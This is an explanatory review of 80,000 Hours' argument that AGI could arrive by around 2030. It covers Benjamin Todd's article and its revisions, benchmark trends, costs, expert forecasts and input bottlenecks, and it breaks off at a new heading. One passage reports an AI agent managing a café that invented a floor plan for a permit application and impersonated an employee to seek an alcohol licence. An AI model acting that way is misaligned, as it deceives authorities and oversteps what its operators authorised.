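# 80,000 Hours on AGI Timelines and Benjamin Todd's "The Case for AGI by 2030"

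## What 80,000 Hours published and what it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. Since March 2025 it has argued that AGI could arrive by about 2030 and that its readers should plan their careers with this in mind.

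The main statement of the argument is an article by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, first titled "The case for AGI by 2030". Todd describes himself as a non-expert and wrote it for newcomers, as the first chapter of a guide to careers that help AGI go well. He wanted it to be easy to follow but more balanced than *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The guide's summary, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, opens with the timelines argument in six short points before turning to risks and jobs.

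Todd begins with a change in tone among the heads of the leading AI companies. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" within two or three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said "as soon as 10 years" the previous autumn, but now said probably three to five. Todd thinks they are all too optimistic. Early readers objected that company heads have strong commercial reasons to promise quick results. Todd replied that he would neither defer to nor ignore them, and that his argument does not depend on what they say.

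### Versions and dates

Todd changed his mind about short timelines. In the current version of the article, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he recalls that AGI within five years seemed very unlikely when he began writing about it in 2014. By December 2024, he was asking in his Substack newsletter how an ordinary person should prepare if AGI came in "just a couple of years".

80,000 Hours published the article on its site on 21 March 2025. On the same day it published Todd's companion piece, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), which reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found none of them very reliable. The site now titles that piece *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Todd posted the article on Substack on 6 April and the review on 9 April. The article also went on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers follow the charity's advice.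 Todd's spoken version of *The Case for AGI by 2030* came out in May under a more cautious title, "The case for and against AGI by 2030". He told listeners that AGI by then was by no means guaranteed, but that one could make "a surprisingly good argument" for it. In the written version he had first asked whether AGI could arrive by 2028, although the headline said 2030. In the recording he asks about 2030 throughout.

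80,000 Hours (2025) sent its newsletter subscribers a piece in June 2025 listing reasons to expect AGI to take longer.

Todd rewrote the article in October 2026 and turned the title into a question. Much of the old text survives, and in several places he quotes what he wrote the first time and reports what happened next, which makes his predictions unusually easy to check. Some of the changes affect the argument:

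- In 2025 he expected the forces behind AI progress to last until 2028 "and perhaps until 2032". Now he expects them to last until at least 2028.
- He used to extrapolate to systems that complete projects of several weeks on their own, and now extrapolates to projects of several months.
- The first version ended with two possible futures, AI with transformative effects by around 2030 or a slowdown. The rewrite has three, with a middle case in which AI reaches that point in the first half of the 2030s.
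- He removed a study that reported large productivity gains for materials scientists using AI, after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated it and said it had no confidence in the data.

Both versions of the article have "by 2030" in the title. That date was nearly five years away when the first version was published and a little over three years away when the second was, so Todd is now defending a shorter timeline than he was before.

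The organisation's other main texts on the subject are two long podcast episodes by Rob Wiblin, who hosts its interview show. In the first, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in late January 2026, Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why forecasts had shortened at the start of 2025 and lengthened again in the second half of the year. He listed Todd's article among his sources. The timing was unlucky, because AI agents that could write software with little supervision had just started to win programmers over, and opinion was already swinging back towards shorter timelines. When the charity republished the episode in writing, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, it added an update to explain the reversal.

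Wiblin recorded a second review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, on 3 July 2026, and the charity's forum account posted it on 4 August (80000_Hours, 2026). He went through seven pieces of new evidence and concluded that his timelines had shortened by about a year. He is more sceptical than Todd in places, most of all about whether AI's skill at coding will carry over to messier work.

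### The terms the argument uses

Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, and training compute is the number of calculations this takes. More compute allows a larger network, more training data, or both.

Developers train models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts missing pieces of text, and a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly towards the right answer. Repeating this over trillions of pieces of data produces a base model with broad knowledge. To make a reasoning model, developers then give the base model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics puzzles, and have it write out its steps. When the answer is right, they adjust the model to produce more output of that kind, which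 is a form of reinforcement learning. A reasoning model can also use more computation before answering a hard question, which researchers call test-time compute.

An agent is a reasoning model inside software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory and tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. The user sets a goal, the model makes a plan and acts on it, and the results go back into memory so that the model can revise the plan. 80,000 Hours attributes recent progress to four "drivers": pretraining, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking and agent scaffolding.

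### The argument in outline

Without its numbers, Todd's case in the 80,000 Hours article comes to five steps.

1. The inputs to AI are growing very fast and should go on doing so until at least 2028. By inputs he means computing power and the research effort that finds better algorithms. He makes an exception for a collective decision to slow down and for a major shock, such as a war over Taiwan, where one company makes all the leading AI chips.
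2. Capabilities have risen along with the inputs, so more large gains are likely. Nobody knows how large. If the trends on standard tests hold, AI will be better than people at coding and scientific reasoning and able to finish projects of several months alone.
3. Systems like that could speed up AI research itself, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Better AI would then help to make better AI. Todd thinks this loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one.
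4. The inputs cannot keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030, because money, chips, electricity and trained researchers all start to run short.
5. So by around 2030 either AI is useful enough to pay for its own next round of training and do a good share of the research, or progress slows. Todd puts the "moment of truth" at 2028–2032.

The argument has two conclusions, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first three steps support the claim that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility. The first and fourth support the claim that AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it. A reader who doubts that AI will be much use in research can still agree that a breakthrough is most likely in the next few years.

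80,000 Hours argues that discoveries depend on inputs rather than on time itself, so the chance of AGI should not be spread evenly over the coming decades, as people often do when the date is unknown. Suppose, as a simplification, that AGI needs some unknown multiple of today's inputs, and that each further tenfold increase is about as likely as the next to be enough. If inputs grow tenfold every year, there is one such chance a year. If growth slows so that a tenfold increase takes three years, the yearly chance falls to about a third of what it was. AGI may still come, but later, with its probability spread over more years.

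The way the AI industry has grown makes the fourth step more plausible. As Wiblin explained in January 2026, the industry has expanded largely by taking over chips, electricity and technical staff previously used for other purposes. At current rates, AI will use a huge fraction of all three by 2032, and after that it can grow only as fast as the world builds new chip factories and power plants.

The third step is the most open to challenge. It assumes that the trends in the second step, which come mostly from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, will extend to the less clearly defined work of running a research programme. Todd acknowledges that AI might instead stay poor at ill-defined work that takes a long time, and remain a tool, though a much better one than today's. In that case, the slowdown would come before the feedback loop. He also acknowledges that the choice between AGI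 and a slowdown is slightly simplified. In 2026 he added a middle case, in which AI is already close to AGI when growth starts to slow and could still reach it a few years later.

### What counts as AGI

Todd has changed his definition of AGI. In the first version of 2025, it meant roughly a system that matches human performance at most knowledge work. In the later audio version, he changed "most" to "almost all". In the rewrite for 80,000 Hours, he defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. This is a higher standard, because a system could do most office work as well as an average employee and still fall well short of it. Todd does not use this standard throughout the rewrite. When he extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, he goes back to AGI "in the sense of an AI that can do most remote work tasks", and he sorts his three futures by when AI starts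 to have transformative effects.

Todd defended this looseness in a note to the 2025 text. He argued that there is no single point at which a system becomes AGI, because capabilities vary in strength and breadth, and that it is usually better to forecast particular abilities. A fairly narrow system that was very good at AI research could transform society without being general. A system that could do every cognitive task but no physical ones would still leave much of the economy to people. Todd considered using "transformative AI", a term for systems defined by their effects, but kept "AGI" because more people use it.

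Still, the answer to the question in his title depends heavily on which ability one has in mind, and in 2025 he distinguished three.

| Threshold | Todd's view in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI that reasons better than almost all people, given an hour | "Basically here already" |
| AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research | The one he prefers to forecast |
| AI that does almost all remote work more cheaply than a person | May well take longer, because of a long tail of obstacles |

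His rough test for AI research was whether a team with AI is more than twice as productive as the same team without it. That would be like doubling the number of researchers, which might be enough to start the feedback loop. This threshold is far below AGI by any of his definitions, and it is the one his argument supports best, because the third step requires only AI that speeds up research. Roughly, he sees a serious chance that by about 2030 AI will change how fast AI improves, with full AGI possibly following soon after. "80,000 Hours expects AGI by 2030" is therefore a poor summary of his position. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that 80,000 Hours cites, estimates a gap of one to three years between an automated coder and AI that outdoes experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

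Wiblin tracks the full automation of AI research and development, which is more demanding than Todd's test. In January 2026 Wiblin said he would be pretty shocked to see it in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each of these dates about a year earlier, making 2028 plausible if the trends of the time held.

The gap between these milestones depends on how many different skills AI research takes, which Wiblin lists first among the reasons why long timelines remain possible. If AI has to match everything the staff of a leading company do, including the judgement of its best researchers, then automating the research is nearly as hard as building AGI, and the feedback loop cannot start much before AGI arrives. If many fast but merely competent AI researchers would be enough, the loop could start while AI still cannot do most office jobs. In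 2025 Todd thought it plausible that agents would be doing AI research before anyone had solved the remaining problems with using them for ordinary remote work. Wiblin said in July 2026 that he had no better idea of the answer than he had a year earlier.

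## The four drivers of progress and how the predictions fared

### Pretraining

In Todd's account, the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 came mostly from applying far more computing power to the same methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain on many tests, a pattern researchers call a scaling law.

80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about 4x a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute about 3x more effective each year. Together, these increase effective compute 12x a year. Todd checks the algorithmic estimate against DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low cost set off a crash in Western AI stocks. GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $40 million. The trend implied that training a model of the same quality would cost $4 million two years later, and DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on a better one.

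Todd expects that, at this rate, a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 by around 2028, which he says equals the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The projection is consistent with that rate, since a 300,000-fold rise at 12x a year takes about 5.1 years, or from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to spring 2028. A footnote attributes about 1,000x of the rise to raw compute, which leaves about 300x for algorithms. Five years of growth at 4x a year for compute and 3x for algorithms gives roughly the same figures.

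The comparison with the past is harder to reproduce. GPT-2 and GPT-4 came out about four years apart, and growth of 12x a year over four years would increase effective compute only about 21,000-fold. A 300,000-fold increase would have required growth of about 23x a year. Todd's footnote on the figure only links to a separate model of training compute. The discrepancy does not change the 2028 date, but Todd's promise of a second leap "of this scale" depends on the past and future increases being equal.

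The figure for algorithms is also much less certain than the figure for compute. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* puts the median gain at 16x a year and the mean higher. At 16x, the 300,000-fold rise would take three years. But catching up with a level another model has already reached is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers.

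In 2025 Todd wrote that someone "will have trained" such a model by around 2028, but now he says only that it will be possible. Growth in pretraining has slowed because companies found better uses for their chips, though scaling it up still improves models. When Anthropic released Mythos in 2026, the company's own index of capabilities rose by six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin attributes the jump to a new and much larger base model, rumoured to be about five times the size of the last one. Over the next two months progress returned to its old rate, so he expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies can afford a bigger model.

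### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Before 2023, developers had little success training models to reason. Each step was so unreliable that long chains of reasoning went wrong, and if a model never reaches the right answer, developers have no successful attempts to reinforce.

The change shows up on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the subject can mostly answer and other people cannot, even with half an hour on Google. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it made by training a later model, GPT-4o, with reinforcement learning. It scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs, and its successor o3 reached about 90% three months later. In January 2025 DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a simple version of the method. The reinforcement learning for its model R1 used only about $1 million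 of computing power, and the model learned to backtrack and check its own answers without being taught to.

The method also eases the shortage of training text. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its correct solutions become more training data.

Part of the early speed came from a low starting point. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could multiply it many times over at little cost. Reinforcement learning now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total. It is also inefficient. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare it with letting a model think for longer. He found that matching the gain from 100 times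 more thinking typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Wiblin's explanation is that a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong.

### Thinking for longer

GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute before it lost track of its reasoning. o1 could think for the equivalent of an hour, which Todd counts as about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale as its thinking time increased 100-fold, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force can produce a chart of the same shape, simply by having a model make many separate attempts at an answer.

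Long thinking can also improve the next model. Developers let a model think at length, train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and then let the new model think at length too. DeepMind used essentially this process to make AlphaZero superhuman at the board game Go within days.

In 2025 Todd expected models to think for the equivalent of a month on a hard task within two years. In the rewrite, he says the AI that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics did about a thousand years' worth of human thinking. The figures in his footnote, 100 billion tokens at 300 a minute, come to only about 630 years without a break, though the rate he used for o1 would give about 1,140. Either way, his forecast of a month was far too low.

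### Agents

Todd uses a simple calculation to show why agents can go from useless to useful quickly. If booking a hotel takes 20 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all 20 in only 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them makes the attempt fail, whereas real agents can notice and repair some of their errors.

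In 2025 Todd called agents the most uncertain of the four drivers. By the end of that year many people thought agents had failed, but then programmers took to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks. As far as Wiblin can tell, more data and compute made errors at each step rare enough that handing over a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself, much as Todd's calculation would suggest. Wiblin knows of no new method behind the change.

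### How the 2025 predictions fared

Todd's 2025 article included a table of ten benchmarks with rough extrapolations to the end of 2026. Models were already close to the maximum score on four of them, so those extrapolations had little room to be wrong. The rewrite drops the table but gives new results for two of the benchmarks. These results appear below, along with the prediction about thinking time.

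| Measure | End of 2024 | Todd's 2025 expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original problems | 25% | 50% to saturated by end of 2026 | Models saturated a harder set in September 2026 |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 30 minutes | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Over 16 hours in September 2026; up to 27 in November, on new tasks |
| Thinking time on a hard task | About an hour | A month within two years | Centuries' worth on one problem |

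FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Todd made two forecasts about it that are hard to reconcile. The March forecast, shown in the table, started from o3's score of 25% in December 2024, so it must refer to the original problems, because Epoch released the harder Tier 4 set later. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but his later account doesn't name a tier. Either he meant the original problems and had become much more pessimistic since March, or he meant Tier 4, where scores started lower. GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 in September 2026, so the August forecast was far too low on either reading, and the March forecast was right only at the top of its range.

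The time horizon measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long the model works.

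Todd's forecast of six hours was close to the pre-2024 trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, a 30-minute horizon grows to about five hours in two years, compared with 32 hours if it doubles every four months. Actual growth was closer to the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours and 50 minutes by early January, when AXRP published the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), so Todd's figure was almost a year too late. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

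That doubling time means growth of about 10x a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had found the same rate after an earlier METR update and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Growth had not slowed by November.

The 27 hours and the 30 minutes come from different sets of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. The horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by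 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still gives about 12 hours, twice what Todd expected.

Todd was too cautious about science as well. In 2025 he thought answering unsolved scientific questions might be "the next leap" after 2026. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems.

One study Todd used as evidence that AI was helping science turned out to be worthless. In 2025 he cited its finding that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at discovering new materials, and said he expected many more results like it. An Effective Altruism Forum reader from a related field objected that the figure applied only to the best tenth of researchers. Across the firm, the tool had reportedly raised patents by about 40% and prototypes by 20%, which the reader saw as a one-off gain that would stop at the next bottleneck. Todd replied that these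 effects were still meaningful and that he only meant to show AI was already helping science. The reader doubted the study's importance and quality but accepted its numbers as real. MIT later disowned the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Todd's wider argument did not depend on the study, but it was the only measurement he cited of AI making scientists more productive.

### What longer thinking costs

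If models improve mainly by thinking for longer, every answer costs more, and progress could become too expensive to use. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) tried to measure how much of the improvement came from longer thinking. Ord compared an Anthropic reasoning model with the ordinary model he assumed it was built on. He attributed the reasoning model's gain at the same number of tokens to training, and the rest to longer thinking. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer thinking added 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer thinking accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier.

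Two months later, Ord published *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon rose with the money spent per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord thought hourly costs were probably rising exponentially, but he called the evidence moderate and warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates.

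Wiblin accepted this analysis in his January 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours. He said that more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from extra thinking time, and that companies could not repeat those gains until they had many more chips. The February update to the written version added a reply from Epoch AI. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that costs can be high at first but argues that they do not last, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. The update put the fall at roughly 5–10x a year.

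*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the more basic objection that a model will naturally use more compute on a bigger task, and a person would cost more too. The important question is whether AI is getting more expensive relative to people.

Anders Cairns Woodruff (2026) measured this with METR's data in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*. When a model completed a task near its 50% horizon, it typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this ratio had not risen as models improved. He also found that horizons would still have doubled about every three months if companies had refused to spend more than 1/32 of the human cost.

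Woodruff thinks Ord's method inflated the hourly figures. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes with tasks much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, Ord's budget had to be large enough for a four-hour task, but he divided it by a horizon of 1.6 hours. In Woodruff's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10. Woodruff's own figure is biased in the other direction, because models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. When he included failures, costs rose for some reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend.

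In July Wiblin partly retracted his January claim. He noted that the evidence came from one analysis of one benchmark, but he no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much in the next few years. He added that because the model cost only 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think 30 times longer without paying more than it would for a person, though this gain would come only once.

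Ord may still be right that most of the early gains on fixed sets of questions came from longer thinking. Woodruff's evidence shows only that the cost has not so far grown faster than the value of the work.

### Will the gains carry over to messy work?

Todd thinks the best case against him grants that AI will become superhuman at much of mathematics and coding. Most professional work, however, has unclear goals, needs a lot of context and takes months to show whether it succeeded. Developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning on work like that, and the training data contains few examples of it. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

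Todd replies that AI is improving at messy work too, though from a lower base. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without special training in it. And judging a business plan is easier than writing one, so AI models can grade each other's attempts and provide some of the missing feedback.

The evidence for this kind of carry-over is mixed. Wiblin said in January that reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. He thought that if agents were now improving at such tasks, it was because companies had trained them on those tasks directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, had been faster since reasoning models arrived.

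METR's horizons are also much shorter at higher reliability. In September 2026 the best models passed 16 hours at 50% success but managed only about three hours at 80%. Extra attempts do not fully close the gap, because by METR's rule of thumb, models that succeed half the time at tasks of a given length never complete a third of those tasks. Wiblin adds that METR's human testers were new to each codebase, and that an employee who knew the code might need as little as a tenth of the time.

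The results get worse as the tests come closer to a whole job. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI models. AA-Briefcase tests models on a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and competing demands from colleagues. Fable 5 ranked first there too, but met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

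Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, went further and put AI in charge of real businesses. The agent running its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its AI manager handled daily operations tolerably but did almost no strategic planning. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so the agents' mistakes are better evidence of what they still lack than the losses are.

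METR's November tests found a similar weakness in research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

All this shows that AI is still poor at messy work, which Todd accepts. His argument depends on it improving fast enough, and in July Wiblin knew of no test that could show whether the gap between clean and messy tasks was growing or shrinking. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) has since compared forecasts based on METR's horizons, including one Todd had posted, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at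 OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

If horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they do on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Todd's projected date for month-long tasks would then slip from 2028 to around 2030 for real work. But Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, in which case the delay is getting longer. Four months is a short record, and staff may be giving the models harder work as they improve.

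## Expert forecasts, limits on growth and Todd's odds

### What forecasters expect

Todd would have preferred to leave the question of AGI timelines to experts, but decided he couldn't. His companion review for 80,000 Hours compares the years in which five groups expected the chance of AGI to reach 25%. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting political events, and Samotsvety is a team of especially successful superforecasters.

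| Group and date | Definition of AGI | 25% chance by | Weaknesses Todd lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | Unclear | 2026 | Selection bias, reasons to hype, no forecasting expertise, too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Does every task better than people | About 2032 | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Four conditions, including robotic skills | 2027 | Unusually interested in AI; skill at near-term questions may not carry over |
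| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same as Metaculus | 2047 | Know less about AI; answered before ChatGPT; some forecasts already wrong; same doubt about near-term skill |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Same as Metaculus | About 2029 | Same doubt about near-term skill; more inclined to think AI matters |

The definitions of AGI differ too much for the forecast years to be directly comparable. The Metaculus definition requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, but not long independent projects or new scientific ideas. Todd points out that a system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

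The researchers' answers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it would automate every occupation by 2079. Todd finds this odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, though some respondents may have been thinking of jobs like the priesthood, where people want a human. The same researchers gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but a 25% chance that it could do everything by about then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys and adds that no expert has a track record on AGI.

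Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Todd of a double standard because he opens his article with the predictions of three company heads, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, then discounts the researchers and superforecasters who expect AGI later. One reader cited the researchers' 50% date for automating all jobs, 2116, and the superforecasters' 50% date for AGI, 2081. Todd replied that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2022 and had been very wrong about computing power, and that publishing AI research is a different skill from forecasting. A reader then asked why he had quoted the company heads. Readers also complained that Amodei had said "two or three years" in 2023 and was still saying it in 2025. Amodei's defenders answered that in 2023 he meant a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is much easier than original research.

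The charge is fair about the article's opening, and the 2026 rewrite still begins with the same three people. The review is more even-handed, since it covers the company heads' incentives and past over-optimism as well as everyone else's faults. Todd's main argument doesn't use any of these forecasts as a premise.

Newer forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2026, those dates had moved to 2029 and 2033. Most of that shift had happened by late October 2025, when the median on the site's main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033. The trend then reversed, and in the second half of 2026 Metaculus showed a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

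The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again shortened their forecasts, this time slightly, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), noting that the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

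A much larger panel expects AGI decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 is nearer 20%.

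The panel has underestimated AI progress on tests with clear answers. Its median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030. The best models were at about three hours in September 2026, and would reach eight in early 2027 if horizons kept doubling every four months. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey of the panel gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but AI solved one the following year.

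That is a reason to discount the panel's dates somewhat, but forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't seem to be related to their views on AGI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had since resolved, and found no overall difference in accuracy.

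### Why growth should slow around 2030

Todd prefers to reason from the inputs to AI progress. He expects the yearly chance of AGI to peak before about 2030 and then fall, because four things will run short.

In the 2026 rewrite for 80,000 Hours, money is the least of these limits. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could, in 2028, train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another 100-fold increase would cost trillions of dollars, comparable to investment in railways during the industrial revolution. AI companies could afford that if their revenue reached trillions.

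Chips are harder to get, even for companies with enough money. In 2025 Todd thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, because phones used most of its advanced capacity. By October 2026 AI chips already took up about half of it. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those need lithography machines that only ASML makes. The shortage is already raising prices. Wiblin reported in July that renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December, although newer chips were available and the world's stock of AI compute was tripling every year.

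Electricity could also limit growth. At current sales, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. The number of researchers is another limit, because each discovery makes the next one harder and steady progress therefore needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, doubling roughly every 14 months. Todd thinks the workforce can keep growing exponentially until the end of the decade. After that, algorithmic progress would slow both because the workforce would grow more slowly and because researchers would have less additional computing power to test their ideas.

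By Todd's figures, ASML might support only 20% more chip production a year from 2029, while each chip improves by 30% a year. Together these give 56% more computing power a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which he rounds to 50%. Computing power currently grows by about 200% a year.

In 2025 Todd used similar numbers to argue that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew "by just 50% annually", a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. This is right only if 50% is their combined growth rate. At the 12x a year Todd uses elsewhere, effective compute grows about 500-fold in 2.5 years. The same increase would take about 15 years at a combined 50% a year, but between seven and eight if compute and algorithms each improved by 50%, because effective compute would then grow 2.25x a year.

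The rewrite drops the 14 years. Todd now expects progress that used to take two years to take three to five if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows dramatically. Two years at 12x a year is a 144-fold increase, which would take 3.2 years if compute grew 56% a year and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, close to the low end of his first range. For the same increase to take five to seven years, algorithmic gains would have to drop to between 1.3x and 1.7x a year, which is plausible if researchers lack chips for experiments.

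The 2026 figures imply a much gentler slowdown than the 2025 ones. If we again assume that each equal multiple of inputs is equally likely to produce AGI, the 2025 figures would cut the yearly chance to less than a fifth of its earlier level, and the 2026 figures would cut it to about 30–40% of that level. Todd also thinks companies might overcome the limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years, and trillions in AI revenue could pay for far more.

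### The research feedback loop

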